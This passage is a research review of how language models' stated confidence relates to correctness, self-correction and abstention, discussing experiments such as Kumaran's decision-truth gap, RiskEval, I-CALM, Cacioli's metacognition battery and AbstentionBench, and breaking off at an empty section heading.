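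Researchers have studied these earlier corrections mostly by planting mistakes. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of Qwen3-4B and three larger models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Qwen3-4B openly recovered in 42.7% of GSM8K cases and 81.9% of MATH-500 cases. The other three rarely corrected the reasoning on GSM8K but still gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases.

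Other experiments with planted mistakes support the same conclusion. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that 27% of continuations corrected the error and 45% silently avoided it. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that even models not trained in long reasoning often recovered.

Models recover much less often from their own mistakes than from errors inserted into their reasoning. When the models studied by Phan and colleagues reached a wrong conclusion on GSM8K without interference, their final answer was right in only about 5% to 11% of cases. Phan and colleagues report figures below 2% because they count recoveries as a share of all problems, not just those with a wrong conclusion. An inserted slip such as 3 + 4 = 6 is easy to spot because the model would seldom write it, whereas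 the model's own mistakes were plausible enough for it to write.

Theron's experiment has not been repeated on reasoning models, and its largest model had under 15 billion parameters. Zhang tested Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which corrected 27 wrong GSM8K answers and made 31 right ones wrong, but a length limit cut off about half of its first reasoning traces. Stav and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro's score on SAT rose from 97% to 100%, which left almost no errors to study.

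A more informative test would label mistakes that occur naturally in long reasoning before the model reaches any candidate answer. It would then compare how often the model goes back after a faulty step with how often it does after a comparable sound one.

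## The view that stated confidence reflects commitment to an answer

Dharshan Kumaran, first author of the four-phase abstention study, argues in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) that a model's verbal confidence mostly reflects how ready it is to stand by its answer. This questions the usual reading of verbal confidence. When a model calls an answer "almost certain", most people take this as an estimate that the answer is very likely right. The views described so far share that reading and disagree about how good the estimate is and whether the model acts on it.

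The experiment adapts a design from animal research in which a rodent judges which odour dominates a mixture, then either waits for a reward or gives up and starts a new trial. In Kumaran's version, a model first answers a question from a prompt that doesn't mention abstention. In a separate request, it sees the question and its answer and rates how likely the answer is to be right, either on a ten-step worded scale or as a number from 0 to 100. In a later request, it sees the answer again without the rating and either commits to it, which sends the answer to a fictitious user, or abstains, which sends "I don't know".

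### The decision-truth gap

Kumaran asks how well the same confidence ratings predict two different things, whether the answer is right and whether the model later withholds it. The difference is the decision-truth gap:

decision-truth gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness

The AUROC for abstention is the chance that a randomly chosen committed answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen withheld one. For Gemma 4 31B on SimpleQA, the worded ratings predicted well whether the model would commit to an answer (AUROC 0.796) but barely predicted whether the answer was correct (AUROC 0.533).

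The first set of tests used four models that answered without reasoning. The questions came from SimpleQA, with four options each, and from the science and mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, a harder test with ten options per question. All four models are well behind the leading ones of December 2026, and one of them, GPT-4o, dates from 2024.

| Model and test | Gap, worded scale | Gap, number from 0 to 100 | Gap, log-probability confidence |
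|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, SimpleQA | +0.23 | +0.23 | +0.14 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SimpleQA | +0.26 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | +0.12 | +0.24 | +0.10 |
| Qwen 3 235B, SimpleQA | +0.10 | +0.25 | −0.06 |
| Gemma 3 27B, MMLU-Pro | +0.12 | −0.05 | +0.02 |
| Gemma 4 31B, MMLU-Pro | +0.18 | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | +0.14 | +0.20 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3 235B, MMLU-Pro | +0.05 | +0.14 | −0.05 |

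The worded ratings had a positive gap in every case, from +0.05 to +0.26. For log-probability confidence, the gap was near zero or negative in six of the eight cases (Kumaran reports seven). The exceptions were Gemma 3 and GPT-4o on SimpleQA, where GPT-4o's gap was hardly larger for worded ratings than for log-probabilities.

The prompt for the final decision included advice to be cautious, as in the four-phase study. Without this advice, GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72% to 35%, but the gaps for verbal confidence remained.

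### Could a simple threshold explain the gap?

A positive gap does not by itself show that confidence tracks anything other than correctness. Suppose a model gives 50 answers with 80% confidence and 50 with 40%, and is perfectly calibrated, so 40 of the first group and 20 of the second are right. It withholds every answer with confidence below 60%. Its confidence predicts abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but the AUROC for correctness is only 0.71, because some high-confidence answers are wrong and some low-confidence answers are right. The gap is 0.29, larger than any in the table, even though the model's confidence is an ideal estimate of correctness and the model uses it sensibly.

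The confidence of Koriat and Goldsmith's students also predicted their decisions better than it predicted correctness, especially on the deceptive questions. The students were mistaken about which answers were correct, and nothing suggests that they were reporting their commitment to an answer rather than how likely they thought it was to be correct.

Kumaran tries to answer this objection by removing from verbal confidence whatever it shares with log-probability confidence. For each model and test, a regression predicts the verbal rating from log-probability confidence, and the analysis keeps only the residual, the part of the rating that the regression does not predict. Log-probability confidence is used as a proxy for the evidence that the answer is right because it was the best available predictor of correctness in these models, with AUROCs from 0.62 to 0.80.

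Kumaran compares two accounts. In the first, verbal confidence is a noisy reading of the evidence, and the model abstains when it is too low. Kumaran then expects the residual to be pure noise that predicts neither correctness nor abstention. In the second, verbal confidence also contains a separate readiness to commit, so the residual should predict abstention but not correctness. The results matched the second account. The residual of the worded ratings had a median AUROC of 0.64 for abstention and 0.49 for correctness.

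However, the first account can produce the same pattern. Suppose the log-probabilities put two answers at 60%, and answers of both kinds are in fact right 60% of the time. The model misjudges the first as 70% likely to be right and the second as 50%, reports those figures, and withholds any answer below 60%. The residuals, +10 and −10 points, perfectly predict the two decisions but do not predict correctness at all. Both reports are still estimates of correctness, though inaccurate ones. Kumaran's prediction for the first account holds only if the noise affects the report but not the decision. Under the rule as Kumaran states it, the model abstains when its confidence, including noise, falls below the threshold, so the noise affects both.

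The rating and the decision could share an error even though they came from separate requests. Both requests contained the same question and answer, so a familiar-sounding name, for example, could have raised both the model's stated confidence and its chance of committing to the answer.

Kumaran also argues from cases where the residual predicted correctness worse than chance, with AUROCs as low as 0.40. If the residual were extra evidence about truth, he argues, a lower value should go with more errors, not fewer. But the subtraction can create this reversal, because when answers share the same rating, the residual ranks them by their log-probability confidence in reverse. This happened with Gemma 4, a case Kumaran sets aside as uninformative. The model gave a confidence of 100 for more than 98% of its MMLU-Pro answers, and the residual had an AUROC of 0.215 for correctness, close to 1 minus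 the 0.80 for log-probabilities. Many answers also share a rating on a ten-step scale, so the same effect probably lowers the other AUROCs.

Another analysis avoids this problem by entering all the confidence measures into one regression. Each verbal measure typically added only about 2% of the explained variation in correctness beyond what the other measures explained, while log-probabilities added between 42% and 87%. For abstention, the more useful of the two verbal measures added between 16% and 64%. Verbal confidence therefore contained some information that predicted abstention but had little to do with whether the answer was correct. The amount varied widely. For GPT-4o on SimpleQA, the worded ratings kept only 17% of their ability to predict abstention once Kumaran removed the part they shared with log-probabilities, compared with about 90% for Gemma 4.

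The analysis cannot determine whether this extra component is a readiness to commit or a mistaken belief about the answer that also affects the decision. Either way, a model's stated confidence can closely predict what the model does and still be a poor guide to whether its answer is right, so a model acting on its confidence is no reason for a user to trust it.

### Models that reason first

Kumaran also tested Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen 3 235B in its thinking mode. The models answered questions from SimpleQA, MMLU-Pro, the hard part of the graduate-level test SuperGPQA, and HLE. The worded ratings had a positive decision-truth gap in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and test, with a median of +0.16.

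The subtraction is less informative here because log-probability confidence is a poor measure of evidence in these models. By the end of its reasoning, a model has usually settled on an answer, and the probability of that answer is close to one. Kumaran therefore took most of the readings 95% of the way through the reasoning. Even so, verbal confidence predicted correctness better than log-probability confidence in four of the seven combinations where both were available. For Qwen on MMLU-Pro, the AUROC was 0.70 for verbal confidence and 0.54 for log-probability confidence. If log-probabilities miss much of the evidence, then what remains of verbal confidence after subtracting them still reflects much of that evidence.

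The models' input also included their earlier reasoning, both when they rated the answer and when they decided whether to commit to it. A phrase such as "I am not sure" in that reasoning could lower the rating and encourage abstention, even if no internal commitment persisted between requests.

### Activations after the answer

To look for commitment inside a model, Kumaran recorded Gemma 4's activations on SimpleQA just after its answer and before any mention of abstention, then used linear probes to predict whether the answer was right and whether Gemma would later withhold it. The probes' best AUROC was 0.94 for the later decision but only 0.66 for correctness. In Gemma 3 the figures were 0.95 and 0.64. Gemma 4's three confidence measures together predicted the decision with an AUROC of about 0.82, so its activations contained information about the decision that those measures did not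 capture.

However, a model's own next step is easier to predict than a fact about the world, because the decision depends on how the network processes the prompt, while correctness depends on facts the network may not have. The probe for the decision is therefore likely to be much more accurate than the probe for correctness, even in a model whose decisions depend entirely on an estimate of truth.

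The probes for correctness and for the decision to answer or withhold relied on almost perpendicular directions in Gemma 4's activations, which Kumaran takes as evidence that the two are separate. But in this test the decisions were barely related to correctness. Gemma 4 withheld 16.9% of its wrong answers and 14.1% of its right ones, the smallest difference among the eight combinations without reasoning. Any direction that predicted those decisions well would therefore have predicted correctness poorly.

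The decision was harder to predict before the model answered, with an AUROC of 0.68 at the end of the question. Kumaran concludes that the readiness to commit arises largely after the answer. But the earlier measurement came before the list of options, so some of the increase could come from reading the options rather than choosing one.

#### Steering Gemma 4

Kumaran used the steering test to check whether the part of the activations specific to verbal confidence can change the decision. He averaged Gemma 4's activations for the 100 answers with the highest verbal confidence and for the 100 with the lowest, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. He made a second direction in the same way from log-probability confidence, then removed the part of the first direction that it shared with the second.

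Gemma abstained more often on 200 new questions when the remaining direction was used to steer it towards low confidence as it decided whether to answer. Steering it towards high confidence reduced abstention by a smaller amount, perhaps because Gemma seldom abstained to begin with. The intervention was fairly strong, at 12% of the activations' typical size, but it is unlikely to have simply disrupted the model, because steering in opposite directions had opposite effects.

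Steering along the part specific to log-probability confidence also changed the abstention rate, so the decision seems to depend on both. As with the earlier steering of Gemma 3, the result shows that a direction associated with confidence affects abstention, but that direction might represent readiness to commit, general caution, or a faulty estimate of correctness. The result also doesn't show that stating a confidence level causes the decision. Kumaran claims that the report and the decision draw on a shared internal state.

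### First-order and second-order confidence

Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, more precisely separate evidence for an answer from a later evaluation of it. They define confidence as the probability that a choice was right and compare ways a person could compute it.

Suppose someone judges whether a cloud of dots is moving right (*d* = 1) or left (*d* = −1). The person receives a noisy internal signal *X*ₐ centred on *d*, and chooses "right" if the signal is above zero. First-order confidence comes from this same signal, so the person is surer when its value is far from zero. A person with only first-order confidence can never think their choice is more likely wrong than right, because if the signal had pointed to the other direction, they would have chosen that direction.

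Second-order confidence uses a separate but related signal, *X*꜀, together with the choice *a*:

P(*d* | *X*꜀, *a*) ∝ P(*d* | *X*꜀) × P(*a* | *X*꜀, *d*)

The last term uses the person's own choice as evidence, as if someone else had made it. Suppose the two signals have independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, so that each indicates the correct direction 84% of the time. If *X*꜀ is zero, it favours neither direction, but someone who has chosen "right" should still be 84% confident, because such choices are correct 84% of the time. If *X*꜀ is −1, confidence falls to 42% and the person suspects a mistake. If the two signals are identical, the choice adds no information and second-order confidence equals first-order confidence.

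In models that do not reason, log-probability confidence resembles first-order confidence because it comes from the probabilities that select the answer. Verbal confidence comes later and is only loosely related to log-probability confidence. In Kumaran's data, the rank correlations between worded ratings and log-probability confidence ranged from 0.17 to 0.39. These weak correlations count against the simplest first-order account, in which one signal determines both the answer and the stated confidence.

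The data cannot show that models evaluate their answers separately. A noisy copy of the original evidence would also correlate weakly with it, and Fleming and Daw's framework covers that case. Even if models did make a separate evaluation, the resulting second-order confidence would not necessarily be commitment to the answer, because Fleming and Daw define it as the probability of being right. A good second-order evaluation should catch some of the errors that the first signal missed, but in the models without reasoning, verbal confidence was usually worse than log-probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

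A more direct test would change what a model knows about its own choice while keeping the question and answer the same. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* found that people judged their performance more accurately when they had information about their own response, as the second-order account predicts.

### Seeing one's own answer

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of showing a model its earlier answer. Most of the analysis concerns Gemma 3 12B, which answered 2,000 two-option questions about the latitude of cities. In a second turn, Gemma received advice attributed to another model, along with that model's stated accuracy, and then gave a final answer. The advice agreed with Gemma's first answer, disagreed with it or gave no visible answer, and the stated accuracy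 took one of six values from 50% to 100%. Gemma's first answer was either visible or replaced by "xx", making 36 conditions in all.

Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. Some changes are expected when the answer is hidden, because the researchers sampled answers with randomness. But when the first answer was visible and the adviser gave no answer, Gemma never changed its answer. Showing Gemma its first answer also raised its confidence in that answer, although the question and the facts were the same.

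The researchers compared Gemma's response to advice with Bayes' rule. If a model is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, its confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%

If the adviser agrees, the model's confidence should rise to 90%. Gemma gave opposing advice much more weight than the rule allows, and more than it gave supporting advice. The study also reports attachment to a visible answer and overreaction to criticism in GPT-4o and o1-preview.

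Only the first tendency fits the commitment view well. A model committed to its answer should resist criticism, so overreaction to criticism needs a separate explanation, and the 2025 study treats the two tendencies as distinct biases. The study also complicates the contrast between verbal and log-probability confidence, because it measured confidence from log-probabilities. In Kumaran's later experiment, the log-probabilities came from the model's first answer, when it had no earlier answer to be committed to. When an earlier answer is visible, log-probabilities can also reflect commitment to that answer.

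Models also rate the same answer differently depending on who appears to have written it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) tested six open models on three benchmarks and found that they assigned up to 26% more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers attributed to a user. This difference is better evidence for something like commitment than the decision-truth gap is, because an answer's chance of being right does not depend on its apparent author. The extra confidence also seems to have been unjustified, since presenting the model's answer as the user's improved calibration by up to 26%.

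### Confidence that could belong to any model

If stated confidence measured a model's own ability, differences in confidence between models should match differences in their ability. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested this in 20 models, ranging from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They took 421 to 1,000 questions from each of six benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming. The models said yes or no when asked whether they could answer a question, in most cases without some of its usual context.

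Two models can agree about which questions are hard and still say yes at very different rates. If one says yes to 90% of questions and the other to 30%, an ordinary correlation between their answers will be low even if the first says yes to everything the second does. Moran and Whiting therefore used tetrachoric correlations, which treat each yes or no as showing whether a hidden, continuous level of confidence is above that model's own threshold. They then used factor analysis to find how many underlying dimensions were needed to explain the correlations.

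On general-knowledge questions, one shared factor explained about 55% of the variation. A second factor explained 30%, but Pareto AI, the researchers' company, describes it as an artefact of models that say yes or no to almost everything. The models largely agreed on which questions were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. The factor structure was less clear for mathematics and programming, where the data violated an assumption of the method.

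Moran and Whiting also compared the models in pairs. When one model said it could answer a question and another said it could not, they checked whether the more confident one did better. The correlation between confidence and performance averaged 0.037 for general knowledge and 0.025 for olympiad mathematics. It disappeared when they compared only models of similar overall accuracy. The exception was a set of competition mathematics problems, where the average was 0.072. Reasoning models often solved these problems when asked only whether they could, which gave them an advantage over models that did not reason. Moran and Whiting do not count this as self-knowledge, because the model is using the ability it is supposed to assess, though users might find the resulting confidence just as useful.

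They also asked one or two typical models on each benchmark the same confidence question 20 times. In six of seven comparisons, the average judgment of all the models predicted a model's success better than that model's own repeated judgments did. For Claude 3 Haiku on general knowledge, the AUROC was 0.75 for the group average and 0.62 for its own judgments. Averaging many models removes some of their individual errors, so the group average could predict better even if each model had a little knowledge of its own abilities.

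These results weaken the idea that models use a private estimate of their own ability, but they do not directly support the commitment view. The models made many of the judgments before attempting the question, so they had no answer to commit to. Each judgment was also a single yes or no, which does not record degrees of confidence, and the models' actual strengths were similar, so there were few differences that self-knowledge could have revealed.

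Stated confidence can be a useful guide to correctness, even if it is useful largely because it tracks which questions are hard for many models. *Domain-level metacognitive monitoring in frontier LLMs* (2026) collected numerical confidence from 33 models on 1,500 questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The average AUROC for correctness was 0.742 in applied and professional subjects, though formal reasoning and natural science were harder to judge.

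### When people infer confidence from what they do

Psychologists have also questioned whether confidence always comes before action. Koriat, Ma'ayan and Nussinson (2006), in *The Intricate Relationships Between Monitoring and Control in Metacognition*, begin with William James's question of whether people run because they are frightened or become frightened because they run. The usual account of metacognition resembles the first option, in that a student studies an item longer because they feel unsure of it. In the alternative, the student spends a long time on an item because it is difficult, notices the effort, and concludes that the item is not well learned.

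Under the two accounts, effort should affect confidence in opposite ways. More effort should raise people's confidence when they choose to work harder because something matters to them, and lower it when the difficulty of the material determines the effort. Koriat and colleagues found evidence for both, even within the same situation. Six of their experiments concerned judgments of learning, and a seventh extended the pattern to confidence in answers.

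In people, this feedback can make judgments more accurate. If difficult items take longer, the time spent on an item helps predict whether a person will remember it. Confidence that follows from an action can therefore be accurate if the action reveals something about the difficulty of the task. A model's decision to give an answer reveals little if, like Gemma 4 on SimpleQA, the model commits to nearly as many of its wrong answers as its right ones.

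There is some evidence that ratings of effort are informative in models too. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, had 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, complete 38 tasks and then rate their effort, ability and confidence, among other things. Effort and ability usually predicted failure better than confidence did, and effort was most useful on tasks that required reasoning. Using each model's best rating instead of confidence raised the AUROC by an average of 7 to 10 points, depending on the type of model and the difficulty of the tasks. Choosing the best of several ratings after seeing the results exaggerates the gain somewhat. The ratings also may not reflect the work the models did, since a model could call a task effortful because it recognises that kind of task as hard.

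## Why abstention experiments reach opposite results

Kumaran and colleagues found that models abstain when their confidence is low. Wang and colleagues, using RiskEval, found that abstention hardly changes even when the penalty for a wrong answer is a hundred times the reward for a right one. A single model could produce both results, because the first concerns how abstention varies with confidence and the second concerns how it varies with the penalty.

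Suppose a model answers whenever its confidence is above 40%, regardless of the penalty for a wrong answer, and its confidence on 100 questions is spread evenly from 0 to 100%. It abstains on the 40 questions it is least sure of, so its confidence predicts its abstentions perfectly. If the penalty rises from 0.1 points to 10, the break-even confidence rises from 9% to 91%, but the model still abstains on the same 40 questions. A regression would show a strong effect of confidence even though RiskEval would find no effect of the penalty.

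The free-abstention phase of the Kumaran study tested whether decisions follow confidence under a fixed policy, while RiskEval tested whether the policy changes with the payoffs. RiskEval's measure of policy consistency compares each decision with the threshold that the penalty implies, so it does not show whether decisions follow confidence. With a penalty of 10, the hypothetical model would score only 49%, even though it always follows its own confidence.

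Some conflict remains, because Kumaran and colleagues also varied the threshold, and GPT-4o abstained more as it rose. The two experiments differed in several other ways that could explain the conflict.

### Applying a threshold and working one out

GPT-4o was given its threshold as a percentage and told to compare its confidence with that number. RiskEval gave models only the penalty, so they had to work out the threshold themselves. A model could fail in RiskEval because it never did the calculation, even if it would have followed the threshold once it had it.

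Abstaining was also more attractive for GPT-4o than for the RiskEval models. Choosing option 5 meant consulting an all-knowing model with no stated penalty, whereas a RiskEval model that abstained gave up the chance of a point. This may explain some abstentions that the threshold cannot. The most likely of four options has a probability of at least 25%, so a threshold of 10% should never lead to abstention. Yet GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at that threshold, as Moon points out.

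Penalties sometimes make models abstain more even without a stated threshold. Moon cites a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in which frontier models refused more multiple-choice questions as the penalty grew, though they still did not fully follow the best policy. The models chose better when they were given the decision by itself, or when the task was split into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected reward. Part of the difficulty may therefore be doing all three at once.

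### Payoffs as cues

The I-CALM experiments tested the payoffs in a prompt that already made GPT-5 mini abstain often. This removes one possible explanation for RiskEval's flat results, that the models abstained too rarely for a change to show. Zong and colleagues changed one payoff at a time by a factor of 100. The baseline results match those of the I-CALM prompt without its list of principles, so abstention in the baseline is less selective than with the full prompt.

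| Payoffs for right, wrong and "I don't know" | Confidence needed to justify answering | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, −1, +0.4 | 70% | 48.1% | 10.0% |
| +100, −1, +0.4 | 1.4% | 40.0% | 5.8% |
| +1, −100, +0.4 | 99.4% | 47.4% | 9.4% |
| +1, −1, +40 | Never worth answering | 77.6% | 32.3% |

GPT-5 mini's behaviour barely changed when the penalty for a wrong answer was multiplied by 100, although it should then have answered almost nothing. This agrees with RiskEval, which tested the same model. Raising the reward for abstaining had a large effect, but the model was far from maximising its score. When "I don't know" earned 40 points and a right answer earned one, it still gave about two-thirds of its right answers, even though always abstaining would have scored highest.

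The models seem to have treated the payoffs more as cues about whether abstaining was welcome than as numbers to calculate with. The presence of a penalty also mattered more than its size, since GPT-5 mini abstained more with a one-point penalty than with none. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B, adding principles about truthfulness and evidence improved selection more than adding a reward for abstaining.

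The I-CALM results also suggest that asking for a confidence score affects whether a model answers or abstains. GPT-5 mini answered 56% of questions with the request and 25% without it. Its withdraw delta was 0.44 with the request and 0.30 without it. RiskEval's main prompt asked for a confidence score, while GPT-4o's abstention prompts told it to output only an option number. The request may have contributed to RiskEval's low abstention rates, though neither study tested this.

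### Numbered options and free answers

The way a prompt offers abstention can matter far more than the threshold it states. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models with and without one extra line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." At a stated threshold of 75%, the line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but reduced it by 0.8 percentage points with the line and 5.5 points without it.

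Abstention was already at 93% under the lowest threshold, so it had little room to increase. But four other models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions when given the line, and their rates rose by at most 3.4 points.

Other changes of wording also had large effects. The models abstained 10% of the time when told to answer only if they were more than 75% sure, and 35% of the time under another paraphrase of the same threshold. When they were given no threshold but were allowed to say "I don't know", they abstained 55% of the time. A high abstention rate is therefore poor evidence that a model is applying a threshold.

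Free-form answers are also harder to classify. Choosing option 5 is clearly an abstention, but it can be unclear whether a paragraph of caveats is one. In Moon's test without the extra line, the models explicitly abstained in the first sentence of 12.7% of replies. The main grader, itself a language model, counted another 7.7% as abstentions. For three of the four model families, nearly all abstentions were in this second group, so a program that searched the first sentence for phrases such as "I don't know" found almost none of them. Differences in how studies classify such replies could explain part of the difference in their results.

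### Which confidence the decisions follow

RiskEval judged decisions against verbal confidence alone, while the four-phase study relied mainly on log-probability confidence. The choice can change the verdict on the same decisions. Moon compared his models' abstentions with three signals:

- **Stated confidence.** The models answered only about 6 points more often when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below.
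- **The probability of "True".** In a new conversation, each model saw its answer and judged whether it was correct. Abstaining on the answers with the lowest probability of "True" would have sacrificed about 7 fewer right answers per 100 abstentions than the models' own choices did.
- **The probability of knowing.** Before answering, each model judged whether it knew the answer. Abstaining according to this judgment would have sacrificed about 6 more right answers per 100 abstentions, though the 95% confidence interval includes no difference.

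A reader who saw only the second result would conclude that the models wasted information they had, unlike a reader who saw only the third. Both results also shifted when Moon changed how he treated answers that differed between prompts.

Zong and colleagues found a clearer case in Llama 3 8B. The model's own abstentions under I-CALM had a withdraw delta of 0.49. Withholding the same number of answers based on verbal confidence gave 0.28, and doing so based on token probability gave 0.15. Llama's decisions apparently reflected something that neither measure captured well. A test that treated its verbal confidence as its true belief would have marked many of its better decisions as inconsistent.

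### Models that seldom abstain

The four models that Kumaran and colleagues analysed abstained on 27% to 82% of questions when allowed to. The two studies' results would look more similar if the analysis had included Llama 3.1 70B, which seldom abstained, or had kept the original threshold prompt for Gemma 3 27B, which hardly responded to it.

The studies have no model in common, but both tested a version of Qwen3-Next. Kumaran and colleagues used the version that answers directly, and Wang and colleagues used the version that reasons first. Cacioli appears to have tested both versions with identical prompts in the Metacognitive Monitoring Battery of April 2026. The direct version withdrew wrong answers 29.5 points more often than right ones. For the reasoning version, the difference was 1.5 points.

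### Three patterns in 20 models

The battery has 524 items in six tasks, which range from learning invented words to comparing numbers. Five of them use the keep-or-withdraw and betting prompts. These carry no payoffs, so they test selection under a fixed policy and cannot show whether the policy would move with the stakes. Cacioli sorted the models into three profiles:

| Profile | Cut-off | Models |
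|---|---|---|
| Keeps nearly everything | Keeps at least 95% of answers | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro, 3 Flash and 3.1 Pro; Qwen 80B Think |
| Withdraws nearly everything | Keeps at most 10% of answers | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Withdraws selectively | Average withdraw delta of at least 15% | Eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 |

The other six models fit none of the profiles overall, though GLM-5 missed the third profile by 0.4 points. Two of the Gemini models that kept nearly all their answers, 2.5 Flash and 3 Flash, were also tested in RiskEval, so some of RiskEval's flat results may come from models that seldom withhold an answer under any prompt.

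DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 91% to 99% of its answers, although all of them were right on four of the five tasks. Cacioli suggests that its long reasoning raises enough doubt to make it cautious about everything. It might also have misunderstood the prompt. Either way, its withdrawals carried almost no information about its errors.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average withdraw delta, +39.4%, but much of this comes from the number task, where it gave only two wrong answers on 88 items (97.7% accuracy). It withdrew both of them and six of its 86 right answers, for a delta of +93.0%. Without that task, its average would be about 26%, still above the cut-off.

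#### Asking for a hint

In the sixth task, a model chose before answering whether to answer directly, request a hint or decline. Sonnet answered directly on 98.6% of the 72 items, though it was very selective about withdrawing answers in the other tasks. Cacioli takes this as a sign that a model's monitoring after an answer can be selective even when its regulation before answering is not.

A simpler explanation is that the scoring gave Sonnet little reason to request hints. A right answer earned full credit without a hint and half credit with one, so a hint was worth requesting only when the model's chance of being right without it was below 50%. Sonnet's score of 0.910 implies that about 65 of its 71 direct answers were right. Even if it had requested hints on the other six and solved them all, its score would have risen by only about 0.04.

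Claude Haiku 4.5 requested hints on 13.9% of items, but it scored lower, so it may have needed them more. Across all 20 models, the correlation between selective withdrawal and answering directly was 0.17, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.29 to 0.57. This interval is too wide to show whether the two abilities are related.

#### How firm the profiles are

Cacioli ran each item once per model, so nobody knows how many models would change profile in a second run. The cut-offs between profiles are conventions, and moving them by five percentage points reclassifies 9 or 10 of the 20 models. Twelve models also changed profile from one task to another. The battery's "inverted leaderboard", in which more accurate models are less selective, is also doubtful, because the correlation between accuracy and withdraw delta was 0.16, close to zero.

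The profile in which a model keeps nearly all its answers is the hardest to interpret. Cacioli describes it as consistent with monitoring without control, but a model that noticed none of its errors would behave the same way. On six trick items in the word-learning task, 17 of the 20 models got every answer wrong, kept them all and bet on them all. This resembles the results for Koriat and Goldsmith's deceptive questions, where people's control worked but their monitoring was inaccurate.

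RiskEval provides a separate measure of monitoring for one of these models, Gemini 3 Flash, which was right on roughly 40% of the HLE questions it answered. A program that dropped the model's least confident answers first would have raised its accuracy to an average of 53% across all possible cut-offs. The model's confidence therefore carried some information about which answers were right, which supports Cacioli's interpretation for this model, though on different questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash would have gained at most about five points, so it may have had little monitoring to act on.

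### Questions that have no answer

The experiments so far used questions with right answers, so a model had to detect gaps in its own knowledge to abstain sensibly. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could recognize that a question cannot be answered as asked. For example, someone might ask how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram without saying what the dog weighs. The benchmark combines 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions, including questions with false premises, missing details or no known answer. A reply counts as abstention if it avoids a definite answer, for instance by pointing out what is missing.

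None of the 20 models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, did well throughout, and larger versions of Llama were hardly better than smaller ones. To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they had been trained from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B. On average, the reasoning models abstained 24% less on questions that called for it. They abstained less even on mathematics problems, where they often invented the missing information. Letting one of them reason for longer improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

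The reasoning often expressed doubt before a definite final answer, which fits the view that models report doubt without acting on it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) goes further, reporting that reasoning models register internally that a problem is unsolvable but still fail to abstain. However, doubt in a reasoning trace is weaker evidence than it seems, because one of the two reasoning models was trained to write "Wait" and criticise itself at length. Counting its reasoning as part of its reply also produced more false signs of abstention on answerable questions.

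#### Less able to tell, or more willing to answer

A model may refuse fewer unanswerable questions because it has become worse at spotting them, or only because it has become more willing to answer everything. Newer results from UtilityBench can separate these explanations because they cover answerable questions as well as unanswerable ones taken from AbstentionBench. Lei and colleagues tested four 2026 models with reasoning off and on, always with a hint that refusing was allowed.

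Signal detection theory measures the ability to tell the two kinds of question apart as

*d′* = *z*(share of unanswerable questions refused) − *z*(share of answerable questions refused)

where *z* converts a share into a position on a standard normal curve. A model that became more willing to answer both kinds could refuse far less and keep the same *d′*. The refusal rates on answerable questions and the values of *d′* below are calculated from the published rates.

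| Model, reasoning off → on | Unanswerable questions refused | Answerable questions refused | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (off → high) | 79% → 63% | 12% → 4% | 2.0 → 2.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 86% → 68% | 16% → 4% | 2.1 → 2.2 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 82% → 58% | 18% → 5% | 1.8 → 1.9 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 85% → 76% | 8% → 8% | 2.4 → 2.1 |

With reasoning, three of the four models stayed about as good at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones but became readier to answer. Their answering policy changed, as it would if their threshold for answering had dropped. Only Qwen3.7 Plus became worse at telling the questions apart. The calculation assumes normal distributions of equal spread. Reasoning may also have made some answerable questions easy enough that refusing them no longer made sense. Kirichenko and colleagues concentrated on refusals of unanswerable questions, so their 24%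 drop could have a similar explanation.

Results on unanswerable questions do not carry over to questions where the model is merely unsure of its answer. In UtilityBench, Gemini 3 Flash refused 87% of unanswerable questions and about 10% of answerable ones. The same model kept at least 95% of its answers in Cacioli's battery. It can withhold an answer when it finds something wrong with the question and is given the option, but it seldom withdraws an answer because it might be mistaken.

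### An experiment that would settle the disagreement

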